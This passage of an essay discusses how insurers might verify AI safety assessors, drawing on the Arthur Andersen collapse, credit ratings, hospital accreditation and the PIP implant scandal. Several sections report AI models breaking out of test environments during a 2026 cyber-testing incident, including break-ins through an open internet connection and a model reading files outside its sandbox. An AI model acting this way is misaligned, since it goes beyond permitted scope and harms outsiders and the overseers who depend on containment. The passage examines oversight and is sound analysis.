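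Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare events within a test. A random sample of 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six break-ins, and a 95% chance would have required about 55,000 runs. For rare events, it makes more sense to search every log automatically for a specific sign, such as an outside connection, and have people read the matches. Anthropic looked for that kind of evidence in its review, so the review provides little information about other mistakes in the same tests.

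Repeating an entire assessment can cost nearly as much as the original work. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack. A second team repeating all the analysis might need a similar amount.

Having a second party re-perform a tenth of an assessor's cases would cost much less than having it re-perform all of them. The second party should choose the cases after the assessor has finished, so that the assessor cannot take extra care over them. It should pick some at random, to estimate the error rate, and others because they are close to a pass threshold or many people rely on them. It should report the two groups separately, since the cases not picked at random would exaggerate how often the assessor is wrong.

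### Planting known faults

In re-performance, the second party may make the same mistake as the first. Planted faults avoid this problem because whoever plants them knows the right answer.

In a hypothetical case, an insurer tests an assessor before relying on it by paying an outside specialist to hide 20 faults in material for the assessor to examine. The faults are transcripts in which a model breaks a rule, results with the wrong score, and test setups that do not match their signed records. The assessor knows that it may receive planted faults but not when or where, and it finds 16 of the 20.

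The estimated detection rate is 16/20 = 80%, but 20 faults are a small sample. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% confidence range of about 58% to 92%, so the assessor could be missing as few as one fault in twelve or as many as two in five. An assessor with a true detection rate of 90% would still find 16 or fewer of the 20 faults about 13% of the time. If the assessor found 80 of 100 planted faults, the range would narrow to between 71% and 87%.

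The average can also conceal a blind spot. Suppose the results were as follows:

| Type of fault | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking in transcripts | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong scores | 7 | 7 |
| Test setup differs from the record | 5 | 1 |

The assessor missed four of the five setup faults and found everything else. Even with such small numbers, the insurer should ask how the assessor checks its setups before relying on another of its verdicts. The same weakness could affect all the assessor's clients.

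The exercise can also suggest how many real faults remain. If the assessor finds 80% of faults and found 8 real ones in the same material, there were probably about 8/0.8 = 10 in total, so it missed about two. The ends of the confidence range give between about one and six missed faults. The true uncertainty is wider, because the number of real faults found also varies by chance.

This estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If the 8 real faults the assessor found were only half of the total, it missed another 8. Specialists tend to plant the kinds of fault they already know about, so a high detection rate is weaker evidence than a low one. In Irregular's case, planted faults would have helped only if somebody had thought to include an unexpected internet connection.

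The main demands are the specialist's time and the work of keeping the planted faults secret. Somebody must also remove the faults afterwards so that a developer does not act on a false result. The insurer should use copies of records and test systems and never weaken a safeguard that protects real users. Several insurers could share the cost, but the assessor would learn to recognise the faults if the insurers reused the same ones for too long.

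### Overlapping assessors on some cases

If two assessors independently examine the same system and disagree, at least one of them may be wrong. Comparing their results can expose mistakes in an assessor's guidelines or test questions that redoing an assessment from the same evidence may miss. It also provides data for estimating how correlated the assessors' errors are.

Overlapping assessments would probably not have exposed the open connection in Irregular's environment. A second assessor using its own properly sealed environment might have measured the same hacking ability, and the matching results would have given no sign of the fault.

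The insurer can pay for a second assessment of only some systems. Suppose one assessor examines 20 systems and a second examines 5 of them, chosen at random. If the second catches 45% of the faults that the first misses in those 5, as in the earlier example with an error correlation of 0.5, it will catch 0.25 × 0.45 = 11% of all the first assessor's misses on average. The larger benefit comes from following up disagreements. If a disagreement turns out to have a cause that other systems might share, the first assessor can check the other 15 for it.

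Overlap adds a fee, takes more of the developer's time, and gives another organisation access to secrets. A recent pilot shows how to limit that access. MINT Research describes how AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that hid the model's weights from AVERI and the test questions from Google. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions. Because the questions differed, neither test directly checked the other. But two assessors could use this method to give the same system one secret set of questions and compare their grading. The method would be harder to use to investigate a company's staff, code and internal practices.

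To prevent rating shopping, the insurer should see both verdicts and act on the less favourable one until the assessors have explained the difference.

### Notifying every affected client

When an assessor finds a fault that could affect several clients, it should tell all of them, including those whose results look normal. Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July, which was probably fast because it had learned of the fault on 27 July. But it seems to have had no duty to inform anyone else, so an insurer that priced cover for Google in August would not have known about Gemini's break-ins.

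A contract could require the assessor to notify clients within, say, three working days of finding a plausible fault, without waiting for a full investigation. The notice should list the affected dates and test setups, the verdicts that may be unreliable, and what the assessor still does not know. Each client would then have a fixed time to pass the notice on to its insurers and any regulator that relies on the verdict. The assessor would publish the number of affected clients, but not their names, once that time had passed.

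A notice should be required whenever a test departs from its agreed setup or affects an outsider. Google's reason for staying silent concerned whether Gemini was misaligned, but the people relying on Irregular also needed to know that its environment had failed. A rule that covered only misbehaving models would miss most faults in an assessor's own work.

Notices depend on someone first finding an error, but they then alert everyone else who may have the same problem and prompt other clients to search their own records. They cost little to send, but the assessor may face lawsuits or lose customers as a result. Some notices will also be false alarms. If an assessor expects heavy penalties for every error it reports, it may stop looking for them. The contract should therefore set heavier penalties for late notice than for honest mistakes, and the insurer should not treat an assessor that reports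 several small errors as worse than one that has never reported any.

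## What happens when an assessor that many depend on fails

Notices and repeat checks work only if the assessor survives to correct its mistakes or another can take over. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, one of five that audited nearly all large American companies, disappeared within a year. In 2001 it had about 2,300 publicly traded clients in the United States.

The collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal affected companies that had nothing to do with Enron. Investors had reason to doubt all of Andersen's past audits at once, and its clients had to find new auditors at short notice. The collapse also left only four large audit firms, which made it riskier for authorities to close another.

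### From scandal to closure

On 16 October 2001 the energy company Enron, an Andersen client, announced a quarterly loss of $618 million. Over the next few weeks, as the SEC began looking into Enron, Andersen staff in Houston shredded large numbers of documents about their work for the company. Enron admitted in November that it had overstated its profits for years, and it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

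Andersen disclosed the shredding on 10 January 2002. The Justice Department announced criminal charges against the whole firm on 14 March, and a jury convicted it of obstructing justice on 15 June. The SEC does not let convicted felons audit public companies, so Andersen agreed to stop by 31 August. Hundreds of clients had left before the verdict.

On 31 May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction because the trial judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The ruling did not mean that the Enron audits were sound. By then Andersen, which had once employed about 85,000 people worldwide, was down to around 200, and the ruling came too late to bring back its clients or reverse its closure.

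### Doubt about past verdicts

Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, studied the share prices of Andersen's other clients. In the three days after Andersen admitted shredding Enron documents, these shares fell about 2% after adjusting for market movements. Clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron, did worse. Chaney and Philipich concluded that investors now thought less of Andersen's audits in general.

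Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) dispute this in *The Market Reaction to Arthur Andersen's Role in the Enron Scandal*. They argue that other bad news on the same days explains the fall in the share prices of Andersen's clients. Many of these clients, especially in Houston, were energy companies, whose shares were falling for reasons unrelated to their auditor.

Even if Andersen's troubles did lower its clients' share prices, the reason might not have been doubts about its audits. Investors who lose money because of a bad audit can sue the auditor, and that right is worth less when the auditor is close to ruin. Investors in Germany had little prospect of winning damages from auditors, so a German case helps to separate the two explanations. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008) found in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* that KPMG's German clients lost about 3% of their value around news of a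 fraud at ComROAD, another KPMG client. Damage to an auditor's reputation can therefore lower the value of its other clients, although the evidence that this happened in Andersen's case is disputed.

If investors did lose confidence in all of Andersen's audits, they may have overreacted. Eisenberg and Macey (2004), in *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, found that Andersen's large clients had to correct their published accounts about as often as large clients of other big auditors. This shows that Andersen's audits were not noticeably worse than its rivals', though it doesn't show that they were good.

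Nobody could know that in early 2002. Redoing every Andersen audit would have overwhelmed the remaining firms, so the SEC let companies keep using Andersen's old reports in their filings, even when Andersen could no longer give its consent.

### Finding new auditors for 2,300 companies

Many of Andersen's clients still needed an audit for the current year. Within days of the charges, the SEC allowed companies unable or unwilling to get one from Andersen to file unaudited accounts on time and audited ones within 60 days. Otherwise, companies would have missed legal deadlines because of their auditor's troubles.

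*Public Accounting Firms* (US General Accounting Office, 2003) examined 1,085 former Andersen clients that changed auditors between October 2001 and December 2002. Most moved to one of the four remaining large firms, including all but one of the clients with assets above $5 billion. *Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?* (Barton, 2005) found that companies with more attention from analysts and the press left Andersen sooner. The clients with the most to lose from a doubtful audit may therefore have been the first to switch.

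Andersen's clients moved quickly because the four firms already worked to the same auditing standards and could hire Andersen's staff, sometimes whole offices at once. But some clients kept their old audit team by following it to its new firm. Blouin, Grein and Rountree (2007), in *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change*, studied 407 former clients and found that those facing higher switching costs were more likely to do this. They found no clear improvement in the accounts of companies that changed teams.

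AI safety assessors have no comparable common standard and a much smaller pool of staff to hire from. If METR closed, its researchers could move to another assessor, bringing their skills but also any mistaken assumptions behind their tests.

### Punishing a firm that is hard to replace

In June 2001, before the Enron scandal, the SEC fined Andersen $7 million over its audits of Waste Management, which had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion. The SEC let Andersen keep auditing public companies. Nine months later the Justice Department charged the firm, although its collapse would leave only four large rivals. Authorities can therefore act against an assessor that many depend on, but seeing the consequences may make them less willing to do so again.

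The next large case came in August 2005, when KPMG admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade about $2.5 billion in tax through fraudulent shelters. Prosecutors charged the firm but agreed to drop the case if it paid $456 million, gave up part of its tax business and accepted an outside monitor. KPMG complied, and the case ended in January 2007.

Attorney General Alberto Gonzales explained that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent employees and even the national economy. The General Accounting Office had found that the four large accounting firms audited 78% of American public companies, and that these companies made 99% of all public companies' sales. Many of them had fewer than four firms to choose from, because a firm cannot audit a company if it also does certain kinds of consulting for it.

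Prosecutors may have settled for reasons other than concentration. After Andersen, they also made more use of such agreements in other industries. In 2012 they reached a similar one with BDO USA, a much smaller accounting firm whose clients could have found another auditor more easily. BDO paid $50 million over its own tax shelters. The KPMG deal also did not protect everyone involved, since prosecutors charged more than a dozen of the firm's former partners and employees. The KPMG case fits the idea that having only four firms softened enforcement, but we cannot tell from it by how much.

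An authority that can only close an assessor or leave it alone will find it hard to act against one it cannot replace. Fines, outside monitors and a ban on one type of test are easier to use because the assessor can keep working.

### The interruption to AI cyber testing in 2026

In July 2026, an open internet connection in Irregular's test environment interrupted outside cyber testing, though Irregular did not collapse. Anthropic responded most broadly, stopping all its cyber tests on 23 July. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported on 31 August that outside tests of unreleased models had resumed, so that part of the halt lasted at most 39 days. Reuters gives the length of that part as "several weeks", although Anthropic used those words for a separate pause in training. Anthropic's own cyber tests stopped only briefly.

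Before resuming, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices. Test environments should have no internet access by default, and assessors should verify this before each evaluation. Assessors should also check that each task is solvable, because a model that cannot reach its intended target may look for another. A live monitor should end any run that goes outside its permitted scope.

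OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular informed it of the problem on 29 July and paused the affected tests. OpenAI announced no general halt, promised to review its approach to third-party testing, and said it would continue the partnership. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* later described tests carried out with OpenAI in which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of those tests may have been run before the fault was discovered, but OpenAI clearly did not drop Irregular as a partner.

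Less is known about the other clients. Google and Meta do not appear to have announced a halt, and neither has made clear whether it still uses Irregular. Anthropic wrote in July that it looked forward to more work with Irregular but did not say whether Irregular was among the assessors that resumed testing.

The tests that Irregular still ran may also have covered less. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports, citing one unnamed person, that Irregular cut off internet access for every model it tested until it had a new way to contain them. Any test that needed the open internet would have had to wait.

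No developer is known to have delayed a release because outside cyber tests had stopped. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it announced that those tests had resumed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the company ran most of the evaluations itself. An outside partner observed Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in a test environment to read files outside it, and Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. OpenAI says it at first limited access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers, but it did so because of what the model could do, not because of a shortage of assessors.

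A developer that can test its own models can therefore keep releasing them while an outside assessor is unavailable. The insurer from the earlier examples cannot run the tests itself, so it would have to rely on the developer's word or wait.

The incidents also made Anthropic less sure of its earlier estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was "very low". It raised the estimate to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. As with Andersen, new information from a few cases changed the assessment of many.

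OpenAI may have stayed with Irregular because the fault was limited and Irregular fixed it quickly, but OpenAI may also have had few alternatives. On 28 July, the day before Irregular contacted OpenAI, AISI stopped some of its own cyber tests because models had gone outside their limits. An insurer's substitute assessor could be unavailable when it is needed, particularly if new models expose the same weakness in several test environments.

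### Responding to a faulty test

Suppose an insurer relies on 40 verdicts from one assessor, which then announces that one of its tests was faulty. The insurer first has to find out which verdicts used that test. This is harder if the assessor's clients disclose problems separately. Constantin notes that, for weeks, the incidents in Irregular's tests looked like separate failures by different developers' models.

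A commentary in SC Media proposes giving clients a contractual right to make an assessor check which of their past tests used a faulty setup. Without it, clients may find that logs have expired or that nobody recorded which version each test used. The insurer should treat a verdict as affected unless the assessor can show otherwise. The insurer finds that 18 of its 40 verdicts used the faulty test.

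A substitute can redo three verdicts a month, so clearing the backlog of 18 will take six months. The insurer has to decide which systems can safely wait that long.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) recommends ranking a company's AI systems by how critical they are and how easily the company could replace them. It also draws on a rule that British financial firms must set the longest disruption each important service can tolerate. The insurer can apply both ideas to an assessor's verdicts by estimating what a false pass would cost, asking whether other evidence could replace the verdict, and setting the longest time each decision can go without a valid verdict.

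Suppose each of the 18 verdicts has a 10% chance of being a false pass. A false pass would cost the insurer an average of $1 million a month for an AI agent that can make payments, $200,000 for a customer service assistant and $20,000 for an internal tool. The expected losses in the table are 10% of these amounts.

| Type of system | Verdicts | Expected monthly loss per verdict | Redone during |
|---|---|---|---|
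| Agents that can make payments | 3 | $100,000 | Month 1 |
| Customer service assistants | 6 | $20,000 | Months 2 and 3 |
| Internal tools | 9 | $2,000 | Months 4 to 6 |

If each loss continues until the end of the month in which the substitute redoes the verdict, the total expected loss is $690,000. The payment agents and the assistants each account for $300,000, and the internal tools account for $90,000. Redoing the verdicts in random order would mean an average wait of 3.5 months and an expected loss of about $1.5 million. Reversing the order in the table, with the internal tools first and the payment agents last, would raise the expected loss to about $2.4 million. The substitute does the same amount of work in each case.

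The ranking should include every decision that depends on a verdict. Suppose 60 of the insurer's policyholders use one of the internal tools, a scheduling assistant, and the $2,000 is the expected monthly loss for only one of them. The total expected loss is then 60 × $2,000 = $120,000 a month, more than for any single payment agent, so the scheduling assistant should move from the end of the queue to the front. The other eight internal tools can stay at the end, since waiting six months costs an expected $12,000 each. That may be less than the price of a new test, so the insurer could wait and have the next version of each tool assessed.

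### Cover during the backlog

The insurer should suspend automatic reliance before the new verdicts arrive. Where a contract keeps cover in force because of one of the 18 verdicts, a named underwriter should decide instead, starting with the payment agents and the scheduling assistant on the first day. The underwriter might keep the cover but require a person to approve every payment above a certain amount, which would reduce the expected loss before the substitute assessor had tested anything.

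Cancelling all 18 policies would be excessive. If each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 16 are probably right, and those clients would lose their cover because of someone else's mistake. The SEC's 60-day extension for Andersen's clients is a better model. The insurer could write a similar extension into its contracts, for example by continuing cover for 60 days at a lower limit when a verdict comes into doubt.

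The insurer also has to notify the people who rely on its own decisions, such as policyholders, reinsurers and any regulator that treats its cover as a sign of safety. The insurer should tell them which verdict is in doubt, what cover applies in the meantime and when it expects a new verdict. A policyholder may have used the same verdict to decide how much freedom to give an AI agent, and may need to change that decision.

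### Working through the queue

Six months is the best case, because the substitute will also have new systems to assess. The backlog takes nine months if one of its three places each month goes to a new system, and 18 months if two do. Other insurers that relied on the failed assessor may want the same places, so the insurer should agree with the substitute in advance how many it can have in an emergency.

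The work may be shorter because the errors share a cause. If the fault spoiled either all 18 verdicts or none, the first three results would show whether the other 15 were wrong too. But the fault may have affected only some types of system, so the insurer could give one place in the first month to a customer service assistant. This would delay a payment agent, which would need to be under tighter limits in the meantime. The insurer should revise its 10% estimate and the order of the queue after each month's results.

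The substitute assessor should use its own test where it can, because a repaired version of the old test may contain other mistakes. If the substitute confirms a verdict, the insurer can restore the normal terms. If it finds a serious problem, the insurer should act on that system and immediately check the remaining verdicts on similar systems, whatever their place in the queue. If a decision is due before the verdict behind it has been checked, the underwriter has to restrict the cover, find other evidence or accept the risk in writing.

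## How credit ratings, accreditation and product certification compare

An insurer that wrote its own contracts can end its automatic reliance on a rater in a day. A bank, hospital or surgeon usually cannot, because legislators and regulators wrote reliance on credit rating agencies, hospital accreditors and product certifiers into law decades ago. The history of these fields shows how long errors lasted, whom they harmed, and what happened when governments tried to reduce the dependence.

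### How US rules gave credit ratings legal force

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The highest rating is AAA ("triple-A"), and ratings of BBB− or better count as investment grade. The borrower, known as the issuer, usually pays for the rating and is therefore the agency's client. The relying parties are the investors who use the rating.

In 1975 the SEC began letting stockbroking firms hold less capital against losses on bonds with good credit ratings, so it had to decide whose ratings counted. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), SEC staff settled on the three dominant agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch. The SEC called them "nationally recognized" but never defined the term or explained how another agency could qualify, and it added only four more by 2000.

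Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, calls a rating used in regulation a "regulatory license". A broker needs less capital to hold a highly rated bond, even if it doubts the rating. The issuer therefore has a reason to buy the rating even if investors learn nothing from it. Partnoy, a law professor who has argued this since 1999, believes that ratings became more profitable and less informative as such rules multiplied.

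Others argue that rating agencies depend on their reputation and would lose business if investors stopped trusting them. Bonds with lower ratings do default more often, which supports this view. Partnoy replies that anyone who followed market prices and the news could produce grades with the same pattern. A rating can be accurate without giving investors new information, so the two sides mainly disagree about whether issuers would keep paying for ratings if no rule mentioned them.

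### Current market shares

The three credit rating agencies that the SEC recognised in 1975 still dominate. The table shows their shares of outstanding US ratings at the end of 2023, from an SEC staff report (2025). The last column converts each row's Herfindahl-Hirschman index into the equivalent number of equal-sized agencies.

| Type of debt | S&P | Moody's | Fitch | Largest other agency | Equal-sized agencies |
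|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 50.0% | 31.7% | 12.5% | DBRS, 3.0% | 2.7 |
| Government | 55.2% | 33.5% | 10.2% | KBRA, 0.6% | 2.3 |
| Corporate | 43.5% | 26.1% | 16.8% | Egan-Jones, 6.7% | 3.4 |
| Asset-backed | 20.2% | 27.5% | 19.5% | DBRS, 22.9% | 4.6 |
| Insurance companies | 31.6% | 12.3% | 14.7% | AM Best, 33.4% | 4.0 |

Together the three agencies had 94% of all ratings, down from 98.8% in 2007. Government debt accounts for 77% of all ratings because states and cities issue so many separate bonds, so the first row is weak evidence about other markets. The Congressional Research Service puts the three agencies' combined share of revenue at 91%.

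S&P, Moody's and Fitch have a similar share of the market in Europe. In the UK in 2024, S&P had 34.9%, Moody's 28.4% and Fitch 28.4%, according to the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*. In the EU, the three had held more than 90% for years by 2021, according to *The market for small credit rating agencies in the EU* (2021) by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator.

The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists a newer staff report from April 2026. Overall US shares move slowly, and the three agencies' combined share barely changed between 2022 and 2023. Rankings within a specialty can change faster. *Fitch Retains Top Ranking in MBS & ABS Ratings in 2Q* (Bancroft, 2026) reports that Fitch led in rating both mortgage-backed and other asset-backed securities in the second quarter of 2026.

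### How one assumption spread through mortgage securities

Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the pool, called tranches. Losses fell on the junior tranche first and the senior tranche last. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains why the ratings of senior tranches were so sensitive to mistakes in the rating agencies' assumptions.

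In an example adapted from theirs, a pool contains three bonds. Each pays $1 or, with a probability of 10%, nothing. The junior tranche loses its dollar if any bond defaults, the middle tranche if at least two do, and the senior tranche only if all three do. If defaults are independent, the chances of loss are:

- junior: 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%
- middle: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%
- senior: 0.1³ = 0.1%.

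These add up to 30%, the same as for the three original bonds. Pooling has only moved the risk, but the senior tranche is now 100 times safer than any bond in the pool and may earn a triple-A rating.

Suppose the agency has made one mistake, estimating each bond's chance of default at 10% when it is really 20%. The senior tranche's risk is then eight times what the agency thought, 0.8% (0.2³) instead of 0.1%, and the middle tranche's risk rises from 2.8% to 10.4%.

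Banks also pooled the middle tranches and divided them again. If a bank does this with the middle tranches of three separate pools, the agency calculates that the new senior tranche has a 0.028³ chance of loss, or about 1 in 46,000. The true chance is 0.104³, or about 1 in 890, so doubling the risk of the original bonds has made this tranche 51 times as risky.

Underestimating how often the bonds default together causes a similar error. In the first pool, each bond has a 10% chance of default. If there is a 0.2 probability that a single cause, such as a national fall in house prices, determines whether all three default or none do, the chance that all three default is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 2.08%. This is about 21 times the agency's figure, although no single bond is riskier than before. The same calculation applies to how often three AI safety assessors miss the same fault.

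The agencies made both kinds of mistake in thousands of securities at once. Coval and colleagues quote an investor who asked Fitch in 2007 about its model for rating subprime mortgage securities. Fitch's staff told his firm that the model assumed steadily rising house prices and would start to break down if prices stayed flat for long. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up.

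A second rating gave investors little protection, because the other agencies had also failed to allow for a national fall in prices. The cause was partly bad modelling and partly that issuers could take their business to whichever agency was most generous, which gave every agency a reason not to examine its assumptions closely.

### Moody's coding error

In 2006 banks began selling constant-proportion debt obligations (CPDOs). The fund behind a CPDO earned money by insuring others against defaults by large companies, and took bigger positions after losses to win the money back. Moody's and S&P rated the first CPDOs triple-A, although these CPDOs paid about two percentage points more than the rate at which banks lent to each other.

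According to an August 2010 SEC report of investigation, a Moody's analyst discovered in early 2007 that the model behind some of the agency's ratings had a coding error. The error had raised the model's results by 1.5 to 3.5 notches, or steps on the rating scale. Soon afterwards, a rating committee in Europe voted not to downgrade the affected securities, partly because its members feared for Moody's reputation.

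Investors learned of the error in May 2008, more than a year later, when the Financial Times reported it from internal documents. By then Moody's had downgraded the securities because of market turmoil. Moody's hired a law firm to investigate, announced in July 2008 that some committee members had considered factors that don't belong in a rating, and began disciplinary proceedings. The SEC decided not to bring a fraud case because it was unsure it had jurisdiction over decisions made in Europe.

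The analyst's check worked, but the failure was in deciding what to do with the result. Of the insurer's methods for finding errors, only a duty to notify clients and relying parties within a fixed number of days would have helped with that. METR did disclose its time horizon mistake, but correcting it did not mean withdrawing a favourable verdict from anyone.

S&P's ratings of constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs) led to one of the few court rulings against a rating agency. In 2012 the Federal Court of Australia held S&P liable, along with the bank ABN Amro and a financial adviser, for local councils' losses on CPDOs. The judge found that no reasonably competent agency could have given the securities a triple-A rating. S&P had adopted ABN Amro's model instead of building its own, so its rating was hardly an independent check on the bank's product.

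### What removing ratings from US rules achieved

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their rules with other standards. Bank regulators went furthest and now require banks to judge for themselves whether a borrower can repay, in more depth for large or complicated investments. According to Partnoy, banks may still consult ratings and buy outside analysis, but they must record other evidence and make the final decision themselves.

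The SEC changed its rule for money market funds in a similar way. The old rule required 97% of a fund's securities to have top short-term ratings. The fund's board must now find that each security carries minimal credit risk, based on four factors, including the issuer's finances and its ability to repay in very bad conditions.

Much of the reliance on ratings remained elsewhere. Federal laws on highway and water projects still require investment-grade ratings from two agencies. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission adopted a new rule with a BBB− cutoff. Dodd-Frank did not cover state law or international banking standards, and investors kept ratings in their own policies. In 2015 CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, restricted itself to ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch.

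Partnoy concludes that the reform failed, and he calls reliance on ratings "sticky" because it is hard to stop once many people have started. His examples show that references to ratings remained after the reform, but not how much weight investors give the ratings. For example, a treasurer whose policy requires an A rating may also study each borrower carefully. Partnoy also doesn't compare the outcome with what would have happened without the reform.

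The agencies did not suffer commercially. Moody's shares rose by about 355% between the act's signing and January 2017, compared with 112% for the S&P 500. This fits the view that investors want ratings even when no rule requires them, but it is a weak test because so many rules remained.

The act also tried to make agencies more accountable, but this may have made their ratings worse. A study by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, which Partnoy cites, found that agencies afterwards gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and that investors learned less from their downgrades. The researchers suggest that agencies were protecting themselves against the greater penalties for being wrong, though Partnoy doubts this explanation. If the explanation is right, heavy liability for passing unsafe systems could lead AI safety assessors to fail systems that are safe.

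Regulators who stop relying on credit rating agencies can become dependent on another firm, as happened in US insurance. From 2009, state insurance regulators stopped using ratings to set the capital that insurers hold against mortgage securities. They hired the investment firm PIMCO to model losses on home loans, and soon afterwards BlackRock for commercial property, so each class of securities depended on one firm's model. Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, calculated that insurers needed about $3.7 billion of capital for these securities in 2012, compared with $19.4 billion under the old system. Part of the drop was reasonable, because insurers no longer needed capital for losses they had already written off.

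US insurers still rely on ratings for most other investments. NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, is reviewing whether they should keep doing so for some of these investments. Private loans are a particular worry. According to an October 2025 Financial Times headline listed in *ESMA public response annex* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements warned that ratings of such loans may be "systemically" inflated.

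### The Joint Commission's special status

When Congress created Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, in 1965, it required hospitals to meet safety conditions to be paid. Inspecting every hospital would have been a huge task for a new programme, so the law counted a hospital as meeting most of those conditions if it was accredited by the Joint Commission, a private nonprofit that medical and hospital associations had founded in 1951. Hospitals pay the Joint Commission for its inspections, but they can instead have a state agency inspect them on Medicare's behalf.

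The Joint Commission's authority over hospitals came directly from statute, so the officials who ran Medicare could not revoke that authority even if the Commission inspected hospitals poorly. Other accreditors needed the government's approval, which it could withdraw.

State inspectors checked the Joint Commission's work each year by visiting a sample of hospitals within 60 days of its inspections. *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (Government Accountability Office, 2004) analysed 500 of these visits. State inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had found none at 123 of them. If the state inspectors were right, the Joint Commission had wrongly passed the hospital in about a quarter of the 500 cases.

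That figure is uncertain because a hospital can change in 60 days and state inspectors also make mistakes. But it came from a regular comparison rather than a scandal, and few other fields have anything similar.

Congress ended the Joint Commission's special status in July 2008, with a two-year transition. The commission then had to apply for approval like its competitors, which it received. Medicare approved a new competitor, part of the Norwegian certification company DNV, within months of the change.

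Few hospitals left the Joint Commission after it lost its legal privilege. In a sample of US hospitals from 2014 to 2017, it still accredited 2,847 of the 3,337 accredited hospitals, or 85%. Hospitals had already built their procedures around its standards, and switching to a new accreditor would have meant retraining staff. Removing the privilege gave the government power over the Joint Commission but did little to spread the work among more assessors.

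### Accredited and state-inspected hospitals

The sample comes from *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018, in the medical journal BMJ). The researchers used records of about 4.2 million Medicare patients to compare the accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. They looked at 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery, and adjusted for differences between patients.

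| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of their experience (out of 5) | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Accredited hospitals had clearly fewer readmissions for medical conditions, and state-inspected hospitals had slightly more satisfied patients. The difference in deaths among medical patients (p = 0.03) did not meet the stricter threshold the researchers had set in advance because they were testing several outcomes. They found no significant difference in deaths or readmissions between hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those with another accreditor.

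The study leaves open whether accreditation matters. The main reason is that both groups of hospitals had to meet Medicare's conditions, so the study compares two kinds of inspection and has no group without any. It also neither established nor ruled out a benefit of 0.4 percentage points, which would mean one fewer death for every 250 patients. Finally, hospitals choose their inspector, and state-inspected hospitals are more often small and rural. Adjusting for patients' illnesses cannot remove every effect of that difference.

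Patients had broadly similar outcomes whether the Joint Commission or another organization inspected their hospital. This suggests that losing the Joint Commission would do limited harm if another inspector could take over, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who depends on a dominant assessor.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. An estimated 300,000 or more women received them. Under EU law, PIP could sell its implants only with a certificate from a "notified body", a private certifier that a government has authorised. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German company, which certified it from 1997.

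TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's quality system, meaning its written procedures for making implants and controlling their quality. It also examined the design file, which named the approved gel. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between November 1998 and January 2008. In that time it never examined PIP's business records or had any implants inspected. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before each visit.

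The certificate was closer to an assessment of PIP's account of how it made the implants, but a patient or surgeon could easily have read it as an assessment of the implants themselves. The Future of Life Institute has the same problem when it grades AI developers on documents it cannot verify.

French surgeons noticed that the implants were rupturing unusually often. In March 2010 inspectors from the French medicines regulator visited the factory, found the unapproved silicone and stopped sales. PIP had been using this silicone for most of the previous decade.

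PIP went bankrupt, and its insurance covered only injuries in France. A criminal court in Marseille convicted its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013, in a case where TÜV Rheinland appeared as one of the victims. Thousands of women turned to TÜV Rheinland for compensation, and courts disagreed about what it owed them:

- The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. It must do whatever is necessary once it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. The court left liability to patients to national law.
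- Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a patient's claim in June 2017, because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland reason for suspicion. In a separate case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body can in principle owe compensation to patients.
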